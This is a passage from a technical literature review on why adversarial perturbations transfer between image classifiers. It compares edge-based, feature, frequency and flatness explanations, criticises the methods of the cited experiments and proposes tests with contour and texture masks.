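| DenseNet | 93 | 8 | 84 | 40 |

These results provide little evidence about transfer. The attack was computed on the edge-trained network itself, so it was not transferred from another model. It was also added directly to the edge map, whereas a real attacker can only change the scan, so it did not test the whole system. Every pixel in an edge map is 0 or 1, so a change of 0.015 is tiny in comparison, and that alone could explain much of the apparent resistance.

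Kansana and colleagues ran Canny on attacked scans and showed the edge maps side by side, but did not report how an edge classifier performed on them. At a budget of 0.04, or about 10 levels, noise that was barely visible in the scan became clearly visible in its edge map. Canny thresholds chosen for one kind of image may therefore not protect another.

Training can also make an ordinary network rely more on edges without giving it an edge map. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) used such training in *The Shape of Events* and found better resistance to direct attacks, but they claim this improvement only for perturbations of up to 1 level and did not test transferred attacks.

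### Histograms of edge directions

A histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) is a hand-designed summary of the edges in an image. The method divides the image into small cells, such as squares of 8 by 8 pixels, and measures the strength and direction of the brightness gradient at each pixel. Within each cell, it adds up the gradient strengths for each range of directions. For example, a cell crossed by a vertical outline has a high total for horizontal gradients. The method then rescales the totals within each block of one or more cells, so that a dim image and a bright one give similar values.

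HOG has no trained weights, so an attack cannot transfer to it through learned features shared with a network. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* reports that perturbations computed on a network still fool classifiers that use HOG. The researchers enlarged the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images to 64 by 64 pixels and computed FGSM and ten-step PGD perturbations on a VGG-16. They then converted the original and attacked images to HOG features, using eight combinations of settings, and gave the features to four traditional classifiers and a small neural network.

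Under FGSM at ε = 4, the classifiers lost between 16.6% and 59.1% of their accuracy, depending on the classifier and the settings. For comparison, the perturbations lowered the accuracy of AlexNet, a convolutional network, from 90% to about 77% under FGSM and 83% under PGD.

The experiment has a serious weakness, because the researchers tested the classifiers on their training images. A classifier can partly memorize these images, and any change to one, adversarial or not, may then break the match. This is clearest with the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the most common label among the three most similar training images. An unaltered training image is one of its own three neighbours.

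The paper also reports cross-validated accuracy, measured on images the classifier did not train on. The table shows these figures beside the main results at ε = 4, for cells of 8 by 8 pixels, six directions and one cell per block. All values are percentages.

| Classifier | Training images, no attack | New images, no attack | Training images, FGSM | Training images, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 54.3 | 26.9 | 30.4 | 37.0 |
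| Decision tree | 35.2 | 23.4 | 20.8 | 23.4 |
| Linear support vector machine | 42.0 | 41.3 | 27.4 | 32.5 |
| Kernel support vector machine | 74.3 | 33.4 | 31.0 | 43.2 |

A support vector machine separates classes with a boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest examples. The kernel version allows curved boundaries, which make it easier to memorize training images. Its accuracy on those images fell from 74.3% to 31.0% under FGSM, but its accuracy on new images was only 33.4% without any attack. The nearest-neighbour classifier was more accurate on attacked training images than on unattacked new ones. For these two classifiers, most of the reported drop in accuracy may be the loss of memorized matches.

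The linear support vector machine gives the most credible evidence, because it was almost as accurate on new images as on its training images. It lost 35% of its accuracy under FGSM and 23% under PGD. At ε = 8, FGSM lowered its accuracy to 17.7%, compared with 10% for guessing.

Even this result lacks a random-noise control. The paper suggests that PGD did less harm than FGSM because it overfits to the surrogate. But FGSM moves nearly every value by the full ε, while PGD leaves many values short of that limit, so the FGSM perturbations were probably larger in total. If so, FGSM would do more harm than PGD even if HOG were just sensitive to noise.

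The paper also reports, without explanation, an average cosine similarity of 0.83 between original and attacked images at ε = 8. A similarity of 1 means that two images match except for overall brightness, and changes of 8 levels should normally leave it above 0.99. Either the researchers measured similarity on something other than the raw images, or the perturbations were much larger than stated. AlexNet's fairly small loss makes the first explanation more likely.

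### Why histograms can change when edge maps do not

The main difference is that Canny discards weak gradients, while HOG adds them up and may then magnify them by rescaling.

Suppose that one cell contains a strong outline and its neighbour is nearly plain. For simplicity, each cell is a single pixel, with one total for horizontal gradients and one for vertical gradients. An attack at ε = 8 adds 40 to each cell's vertical total. The rescaling divides each total by the square root of the sum of the squared totals, taken either within that cell or over both cells.

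| Cell | Totals before | Totals after | Rescaled alone, before | Rescaled alone, after | Rescaled together, before | Rescaled together, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | 360, 5 | 360, 45 | 1.00, 0.01 | 0.99, 0.12 | 1.00, 0.01 | 0.98, 0.12 |
| Nearly plain | 20, 5 | 20, 45 | 0.97, 0.24 | 0.41, 0.91 | 0.06, 0.01 | 0.05, 0.12 |

With thresholds of 100 and 200, Canny still detects the outline and leaves the plain cell blank, because the attack raises the plain cell's gradient to only about 49. But when HOG rescales each cell separately, the attack switches the plain cell's main direction from horizontal to vertical, while the outline's direction hardly changes. When HOG rescales both cells together, the strong outline keeps the plain cell's values small, so the attack has much less effect.

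The 2026 results fit this account. Increasing the block size from one cell to 3 by 3 cells reduced the linear support vector machine's loss under FGSM from 35% to 27%. The paper's explanation is that larger blocks smooth out the perturbation, but they also stop nearly plain cells from counting as much as cells with strong edges.

Convolutional networks probably keep weak gradients, as HOG does, rather than discarding them like Canny. Their first filters respond in proportion to brightness differences, and nothing in the networks removes all gradients below a fixed level. A transferred perturbation could therefore mislead several networks through weak gradients in fur, sky or grass without moving any strong outline. For example, the filters that Warnecke and Rieck trained add mostly single-pixel detail and transfer well between networks.

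This makes fine edges a more likely carrier of transfer than strong contours, but it doesn't rule contours out. Some contours are faint, and Cosgrove and Yuille found these easier to hide than high-contrast ones. Canny may miss faint contours even without an attack, so a classifier trained on its edge maps would not reveal whether an attack had damaged them. Canny also marks strong texture edges, so Canny's resistance is not specific to contours. Borji lists attacks confined to edge pixels as future work, and none of the four studies of edge-based classifiers tested them.

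## What else could make edge perturbations transfer?

Edge perturbations could transfer even between networks that don't use objects' outlines. The networks may compute similar features in their middle layers, learn the same fragile patterns from their training images, respond to the same spatial frequencies, or have gradients that point in similar directions. The experiments described below give some support to each possibility, but none compared edges with other parts of an image. Some noise patterns fool several networks without following any object's outline.

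The explanations overlap, because networks that compute similar features usually have similar gradients. Some of these explanations could also describe how a shared reliance on shape makes perturbations transfer, so evidence for them is not necessarily evidence against the shape-bias explanation.

### Similar features in the middle layers

The first layers of a convolutional network respond to simple patterns such as edges and patches of colour. The middle layers combine these into larger patterns, which the last layers use to assign a class. Two networks could share most of their early features and differ mainly in how their later layers use them. A perturbation that disrupted the shared features would then transfer whether the networks relied more on shape or texture.

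Huang, Katsman and colleagues, in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, developed an attack that concentrates on a single layer. The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) needs an image x′ that an ordinary attack has already perturbed. If F is the output of the chosen layer, the ordinary attack has shifted the features there by F(x′) − F(x). ILA starts again from the original image x and searches for a new image x″, within the same budget, that maximizes

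(F(x″) − F(x)) · (F(x′) − F(x))

Suppose the layer has two features and the ordinary attack shifts them by (3, 1). The dot product of this shift with itself is 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. A shift of (5, 1) gives 16, because it is longer and points in nearly the same direction. A shift of (0, 8) is longer still but gives only 8, because it points in a very different direction. ILA therefore enlarges the disturbance inside the network while roughly keeping its direction.

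Huang and colleagues tested ILA on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, using networks that were about 95% accurate without an attack. They compared 20 steps of MI-FGSM with ten steps of MI-FGSM followed by ten steps of ILA. The table gives the networks' accuracy after each attack, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

| Surrogate | Target | MI-FGSM (%) | MI-FGSM, then ILA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
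| ResNet-18 | SENet-18 | 33.8 | 30.6 |
| ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 | 35.1 | 30.4 |
| ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet | 45.1 | 37.7 |
| GoogLeNet | ResNet-18 | 44.6 | 34.5 |
| GoogLeNet | SENet-18 | 43.0 | 33.5 |
| GoogLeNet | DenseNet-121 | 38.9 | 29.2 |

ILA helped far more when it started from the Carlini-Wagner attack, lowering GoogLeNet's accuracy from 90.6% to 57.3%. But the Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works, while ILA uses the whole budget, so much of that gain probably comes from size. (The percentages in this comparison are all multiples of 1/96, which suggests a test on only 96 images.)

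Of the seven layers that Huang and colleagues tried in ResNet-18, the fifth gave the best transfer, although the seventh was most effective against ResNet-18 itself.

They explain this with two opposing effects. To estimate which direction transfers best, they computed perturbations that fool several networks at once. The ordinary attack's shift agreed more closely with the shift from these perturbations in later layers, which makes the ordinary attack a better guide there. In the last layers, however, the surrogate's decision boundary is almost flat, probably flatter than the boundary that many networks would form together, so an attack there fits the surrogate too closely.

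Two experiments support this account. When Huang and colleagues used perturbations that fool several networks as the guide, transfer improved substantially in the early layers but little in the later ones. They also added three layers near the end of ResNet-18, and ILA lost less of its effectiveness in the late layers when the added layers were nonlinear.

All the measurements of direction took place inside ResNet-18, though, so they don't show that other networks compute the same features. They also don't show whether the important features represent contours, textures or something else. Attacks on the middle maps of the edge detector HED also transferred best, but so did attacks on the corresponding VGG-16 layer that had nothing to do with edges.

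Mummadi and colleagues retuned a network without changing its filters, and comparing it with the original could test whether shared filters or shape bias explains transfer. Contour perturbations from an unrelated surrogate should fool both versions about equally often if shared filters explain it, but should fool the retuned version more often if a shared reliance on shape does.

### Predictive but fragile patterns

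Networks that learn from the same photographs may pick up the same faint regularities in them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, make this precise for two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robust if this remains true after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation δ for each image:

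useful: average of y · f(x) > 0

robust: average of the lowest y · f(x + δ) > 0

Suppose certain pixels are on average 2 levels brighter than usual in photographs of cats and 2 levels darker in photographs of dogs. This helps to tell cats from dogs, but an attack with ε = 8 can make those pixels on average 6 levels darker than usual in the cat photographs, so the feature is useful but fragile. If the pixels differed from usual by 60 levels instead of 2, the same attack would still leave a difference of 52, and the feature would be robust.

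Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, fragile or not. Ilyas and colleagues argue that a perturbation that reverses fragile features in one network will fool others because different networks are likely to learn similar ones.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether fragile features are predictive by relabelling training images. For each image, the researchers chose a new class, perturbed the image until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and gave it that class as its label. To a person, the new labels all look wrong, with pictures of dogs labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

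In one version they picked the new class at random, and in the other they followed a fixed rule, such as always changing dog to cat. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test images. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad categories.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 (%) | Restricted ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed, with random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
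| Perturbed, with new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. The fixed rule is the harder test, because the visible shape of each object then consistently predicts the wrong label. A network that had learned only from visible shapes would call dogs "cats" and get almost nothing right. The new network reached 43.7%, which suggests that it learned more from the faint perturbations than from the visible shapes.

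Ilyas and colleagues cite Gabriel Goh's objection to the random version, which is that the perturbation may also slightly strengthen robust features of the new class. Goh found that a network could gain a small amount of accuracy from these features. Under the fixed rule, robust features point towards the original class instead, so learning from them would lower accuracy.

The experiment shows that the useful patterns were faint. It doesn't show where in the image they lay or whether they were textures, since a perturbation could contain a faint ear or beak.

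Ilyas and colleagues perturbed images with a ResNet-50, relabelled them by a fixed rule, and trained five network architectures on them. The architectures that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's perturbations when trained on ordinary images instead. Shared fragile features would produce this pattern, but five architectures are few, and they may differ in other ways that affect both results.

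According to Ilyas and colleagues, Preetum Nakkiran built perturbations that do not transfer and found that a network could not learn a good classifier from them. His result supports the link between learning and transfer, but it also means that an attack can fool a network without using predictive features.

Later work suggests that networks share fewer fragile features than this account implies. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that fragile features are useful to networks that learn from labels but much less useful to networks with other training objectives, such as contrastive learning, which SimCLR uses. In a test on two ResNet-18 networks, one trained with labels and one with contrastive learning, perturbations made for one network hardly transferred to the other. The shared patterns therefore seem to depend on the training objective as well as the photographs.

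*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) used transfer to estimate how many fragile features networks share. It computed L2-limited perturbations on a ResNet-18 and applied them to a second ResNet-18 and a VGG-16. Universal perturbations transferred much less well than perturbations computed for each photograph. The paper concludes that networks share fewer of the features that universal perturbations exploit. The result could also arise if perturbations transfer better when they follow the edges of a particular photograph, which a universal perturbation cannot do.

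The features that networks share may be mostly robust. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* concludes that ordinary networks do not necessarily share many features, even with similar convolutional designs, and *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that robust features are more universal than fragile ones. Wang, Zheng and colleagues measured how similar networks are in their sensitivity to adversarial perturbations. The similarity was close to zero between ordinary networks and consistently positive between adversarially trained ones, and PGD transfer followed the same pattern. A partial overlap between fragile features would still be enough for PGD's modest transfer between ordinary networks.

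An experimenter could repeat the relabelling experiment with perturbations confined to contours in one set of training images and to texture edges in another, with equal area and ε, and train a new network on each set. If fragile patterns explain transfer, the kind of perturbation that the new network learns more from should also transfer better. If contour perturbations transferred better but the network learned less from them, that would count against this explanation.

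### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness changes across an image. A clear sky contains mostly low frequencies, while stripes one pixel wide contain mostly high ones. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) measures these frequencies by representing an image as a sum of cosine waves, from broad to narrow.

For example, a row of eight grey pixels could contain a single edge, with four pixels at 100 followed by four at 150, or stripes that alternate between 100 and 150. Both rows have the same average and contrast. The table shows how much of each row's squared variation around the average belongs to each wave. Waves with an even number of half-cycles contribute nothing to either row's variation.

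| Half-cycles across the row | Single edge (%) | Stripes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 7 | 3 | 82 |

The edge is mostly low-frequency, but the higher frequencies make it sharp. If only the broadest wave remains, the row becomes roughly 94, 98, 107, 119, 131, 143, 152 and 156, with a slope between the dark and bright sides instead of a jump. A low-frequency perturbation can therefore reduce the contrast between an object and its background, and a high-frequency one can blur or roughen the boundary. Either could damage a contour, so finding that one band of frequencies transfers better is weak evidence about whether edges matter.

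Researchers began studying low-frequency perturbations partly because they make attacks easier to find. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) reported that successful perturbations are much more common among low-frequency patterns. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) asked whether the low frequencies themselves helped, or whether any restriction on the attacker's options would have the same effect.

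The experiments used MI-FGSM with a frequency mask. At each step, the attack took the DCT of the perturbation, set some frequencies to zero and transformed the result back into pixels. Each mask kept the same number of frequencies, taken from the low, middle or high range or chosen at random. At one setting, that number was 128² of the 299² frequencies in an ImageNet photograph, or about 18%.

The low-frequency mask always did better than the other three, so its success did not come just from narrowing the set of possible perturbations. At ε = 16, low-frequency perturbations also transferred much better than unrestricted ones to an adversarially trained network, with or without filters meant to remove perturbations. But they did not transfer better between ordinary networks. Sharma and colleagues conclude that adversarial training had mostly removed weaknesses outside the low frequencies,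 whereas ordinary networks also share weaknesses at higher frequencies.

This limits how much frequency can explain, because the contours hypothesis is mainly about ordinary networks. The benefit also did not extend to CIFAR-10 images, which are only 32 pixels wide. On these images, perturbations from one adversarially trained network fooled another 38.1% of the time when they could use all frequencies, 28.8% when limited to the lowest 16 by 16, and 20.0% when limited to the lowest 4 by 4. Without an attack, the target network misclassified 12.9% of images. Sharma and colleagues also warn that low-frequency perturbations are visible in ImageNet photographs at ε = 16.

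Frequency may partly explain why adversarially trained surrogates produce perturbations that transfer well. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) trained two networks on ImageNet, one normally and one adversarially, and found that the adversarially trained network's perturbations had more energy at low frequencies.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization*, apply the idea to vision transformers. They argue that transformers trained on the same data share a reliance on low and middle frequencies, which they associate with shape and the meaning of the image. Their attack, COGO, has two parts. One adds random noise to the image at each step and strengthens its frequencies before the surrogate receives it:

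new strength = old strength × (1 + γE)

E is the frequency's normalized strength in the current image, and γ controls how large the boost is. Low frequencies are usually the strongest in photographs, so they get the largest boost. The other part weakens gradients that seem specific to the surrogate, such as those of channels that duplicate one another.

Gao and colleagues perturbed 1,000 photographs, using transformers as surrogates and ε = 8. The table gives the average success rate in percent with each part switched on or off.

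| Parts in use | Transformers | Convolutional networks | Adversarially trained convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46.6 | 30.5 | 9.8 |
| Frequency boost only | 72.6 | 56.2 | 32.2 |
| Gradient weakening only | 62.4 | 45.9 | 22.8 |
| Both | 78.0 | 63.7 | 36.8 |

COGO's frequency part adds about 26 points on both transformers and ordinary convolutional networks, a large gain at a fairly small budget. However, this gain is hard to attribute to low frequencies. The same part also adds noise and a random mask, which could improve transfer by themselves. An earlier attack, GNS-HFA, varies the high frequencies instead, and in the published results COGO leads it by only about 7 points on transformers and 3 on convolutional networks. COGO also changes the surrogate's input instead of filtering the perturbation, so the finished perturbation can still contain any frequency.

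Frequency also complicates the comparison between masks. A perturbation on a line one pixel wide changes abruptly across the line, so it must contain high frequencies. If low frequencies help against adversarially trained targets, thin edge masks should do poorly against those targets, wherever the edges are.

A fair test would give the contour and texture-edge perturbations the same mix of frequencies. Filtering a finished perturbation would spread it beyond its mask, so the attack would need wider masks with soft borders from the start. If contour perturbations transferred better than texture-edge ones only when their frequencies differed, frequency would be the better explanation.

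### Aligned gradients and flat loss

The first-order approximation used earlier to compare masks also shows how much alignment matters for a whole perturbation. If the perturbation has L2 norm ε and follows the surrogate's gradient, the approximation becomes

change in the target's loss ≈ ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

Here g is the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. The perturbation can still affect the target when θ is quite large. Two random directions in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in magnitude. Gradients with a cosine of 0.05 are almost at right angles, yet the perturbation would have nearly 20 times the effect of random noise with the same norm.

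*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) adds a third factor, the variability of the surrogate's loss. If retraining the surrogate on another sample of the same data would greatly change the loss at the perturbed image, the attack has probably reached a peak specific to that network. Simpler surrogates tend to have steadier losses, and in the paper's experiments, attacks computed on them usually transferred better.

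It reports that these factors matter for classifiers of handwritten digits, faces, and malicious Android apps. The app classifiers don't take images as input, so shape and edges cannot align their gradients. Transfer in general therefore doesn't depend on shape, though shape could still align the gradients of image classifiers.

Recent attacks also look for perturbed images in regions where the surrogate's loss is high and flat. The usual argument is that another network's loss surface is similar but slightly shifted, so an image on a broad plateau will still have a high loss on that network, while one on a narrow peak may not.

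*Prompting Adversarial Transferability via Path Flatness Attack* (Tao, Peng and Wang, 2026) extends this from single points to short paths. The attack (PFA) finds the direction in which the loss falls fastest from the current perturbed image and measures the loss at five evenly spaced points along it. It then chooses the next step to raise a weighted combination of the current loss and the average loss at those points. Raising the low points flattens the loss surface around the image. PFA repeats the calculation from several random starting points nearby and averages the gradients.

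The table compares the average success rates of PFA and other attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, across the eight networks other than the surrogate. Three of the eight are adversarially trained. The published averages are a few points higher because they also include the surrogate.

| Attack | Addition to the basic gradient | Inception-v3 as surrogate (%) | ResNet-50 as surrogate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
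| MI-FGSM | Momentum | 33.7 | 56.8 |
| VMI | Momentum and gradients at nearby images | 48.6 | 73.5 |
| GRA | Momentum and gradients at nearby images | 50.2 | 78.1 |
| PGN | Momentum and a penalty on steep loss | 55.0 | 79.6 |
| PFA | Momentum and a flatter path | 56.8 | 80.9 |

Attacks that explicitly aim for flatness transfer best, but GRA, which averages gradients over nearby images, achieves most of their improvement over MI-FGSM. With ResNet-50, GRA gains 21 points and PFA gains 24. Averaging may itself lead to flatter regions, or it may just remove noise from the gradient, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of flatness, though none of these attacks uses the locations of edges.

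Alignment and flatness describe what makes a perturbation transfer, but not which features are responsible. Different networks' gradients might even align at contours because the networks all use shape. If so, the cosine between two networks' gradients should rise under a contour mask as both networks become more shape-biased, and rise less under a texture-edge mask. If it stayed the same under the contour mask, something other than shape would have to explain the alignment.

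To check the role of flatness separately, an experimenter could run the contour and texture-edge attacks with and without PFA's flattening. If the contour attack transferred better than the texture-edge attack only without flattening, the likely reason would be that ordinary contour perturbations happen to end up in flatter regions of the loss surface.

### Attacks directed at texture

If disturbing contours were necessary for transfer, attacks on texture should fool few networks. Two such attacks fooled many, although neither is as clean a test as it seems.

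Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *AdvSmo*, remove line-like texture from an image. They use Gabor filters, which are small striped patterns that respond strongly to lines of a particular direction and width. The attack applies such a filter and subtracts its response R from the image:

x′ = x − R

The attack computes no gradient, but it needs suitable filter settings. Xia and colleagues chose these settings on VGG-16, discarding those that fooled it less than 80% of the time, then tested the attack on VGG-16 and seven other networks. The average success rate on the other seven was 89% for CIFAR-10 and 93% for Tiny ImageNet. The lowest rate on any network was 81%.

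The images change a great deal, however. The permitted mean squared error is 0.020 to 0.038. If this is on a scale from 0 to 1, a typical pixel changes by 36 to 50 levels, far more than the usual limit of 16. Xia and colleagues also limit the largest change to 19.8 and 27.2, but these limits are smaller than the typical change, so they can't be on the same scale. The unrounded limits are whole numbers when multiplied by 255 (5,054 and 6,934), so they may be sums over many pixels. The permitted images score only 0.08 to 0.13 on the structural similarity index, where identical images score 1. Changes this large could fool most networks even if the networks share no specific weakness.

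The attack probably affects contours as well as texture. A Gabor filter responds to a line whether it belongs to a zebra's stripes or to the edge of a table, so subtracting the response also weakens contours that run in the same direction as the texture. AdvSmo shows that an attack can succeed by removing lines throughout the image, but not that it can succeed without changing contours.

Procedural noise gives better evidence, because its patterns don't depend on the photograph. Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, used formulas that graphics programmers rely on to draw natural-looking surfaces. For Perlin noise, they assign random directions to the points of a grid, blend them smoothly and add up versions at several scales. They then pass the result S through a sine function:

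pattern = sin(2π · φ · S)

Where S rises gradually, the sine goes up and down repeatedly, producing bands like wood grain. A larger φ makes the bands narrower. Gabor noise consists of many copies of a small striped patch scattered over the image. Both kinds of noise were designed to contain many edges close together.

Co and colleagues added the patterns to 5,000 ImageNet photographs and tested VGG-19, ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and two versions of Inception-ResNet-v2, one of them adversarially trained. A single pattern fooled a network on up to 90% of the photographs. Randomly chosen patterns fooled the networks on more than half of the photographs on average, far more than random noise with the same per-pixel limit. When the attacker could use a different pattern for each photograph, the patterns fooled each network on more than 72% of the photographs.

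In one example, a network labelled a cat "tabby" with a probability of 0.71 before the attack. Afterwards, its top label was "shower curtain", and "quilt" was also in the top three. The network seems to treat the added pattern as the surface of an object, as with the "window screen" labels that Warnecke and Rieck obtained.

The same simple family of procedural noise patterns fools networks with different designs, so these networks must share a weakness. This is not transfer in the strict sense, because the noise is computed without a surrogate network. The patterns' edges fall in the same places whatever the photograph shows, so they line up with an object's outline only by chance. An attack can therefore work on several networks without targeting contours.

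The noise still covers every outline and may partly obscure it. An experimenter could test whether the noise needs to damage contours at all by leaving a narrow gap in it along each object's outline. If the success rate were hardly lower than with gaps of the same area elsewhere, the effect would have to come from the rest of the pattern.

Damaging contours may still be an effective attack. A network can have several weaknesses, and neither study compared its attack with a perturbation of the same size on contours. A contour perturbation might work with fewer pixels or a smaller ε, and the earlier results for contour patterns on object detectors fit this.

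### Predictions for masks and shape bias

The table applies when the contour and texture-edge masks have the same area and ε. Only the shape explanation predicts in advance which mask should transfer better, so each of the other explanations needs a further measurement to make a testable prediction.

| Explanation | Perturbation on contours | Perturbation on texture edges | Networks with more shape bias |
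|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reliance on shape | Transfers better | Transfers worse | Contours gain a larger lead |
| Similar middle-layer features | Leads only if it disturbs shared features more | Equal if it disturbs them as much | Little change if the filters stay the same |
| Shared fragile patterns | Leads only if a new network learns more from it | Leads if a new network learns more from it | Change only if the fragile patterns change |
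| Spatial frequency | No lead once frequencies match | Equal once frequencies match | Little change if frequency sensitivity stays the same |
| Gradient alignment and flatness | Leads only where the target's gradients are larger or better aligned, or the loss is flatter | Leads under the same conditions | Change only if gradients or flatness change |
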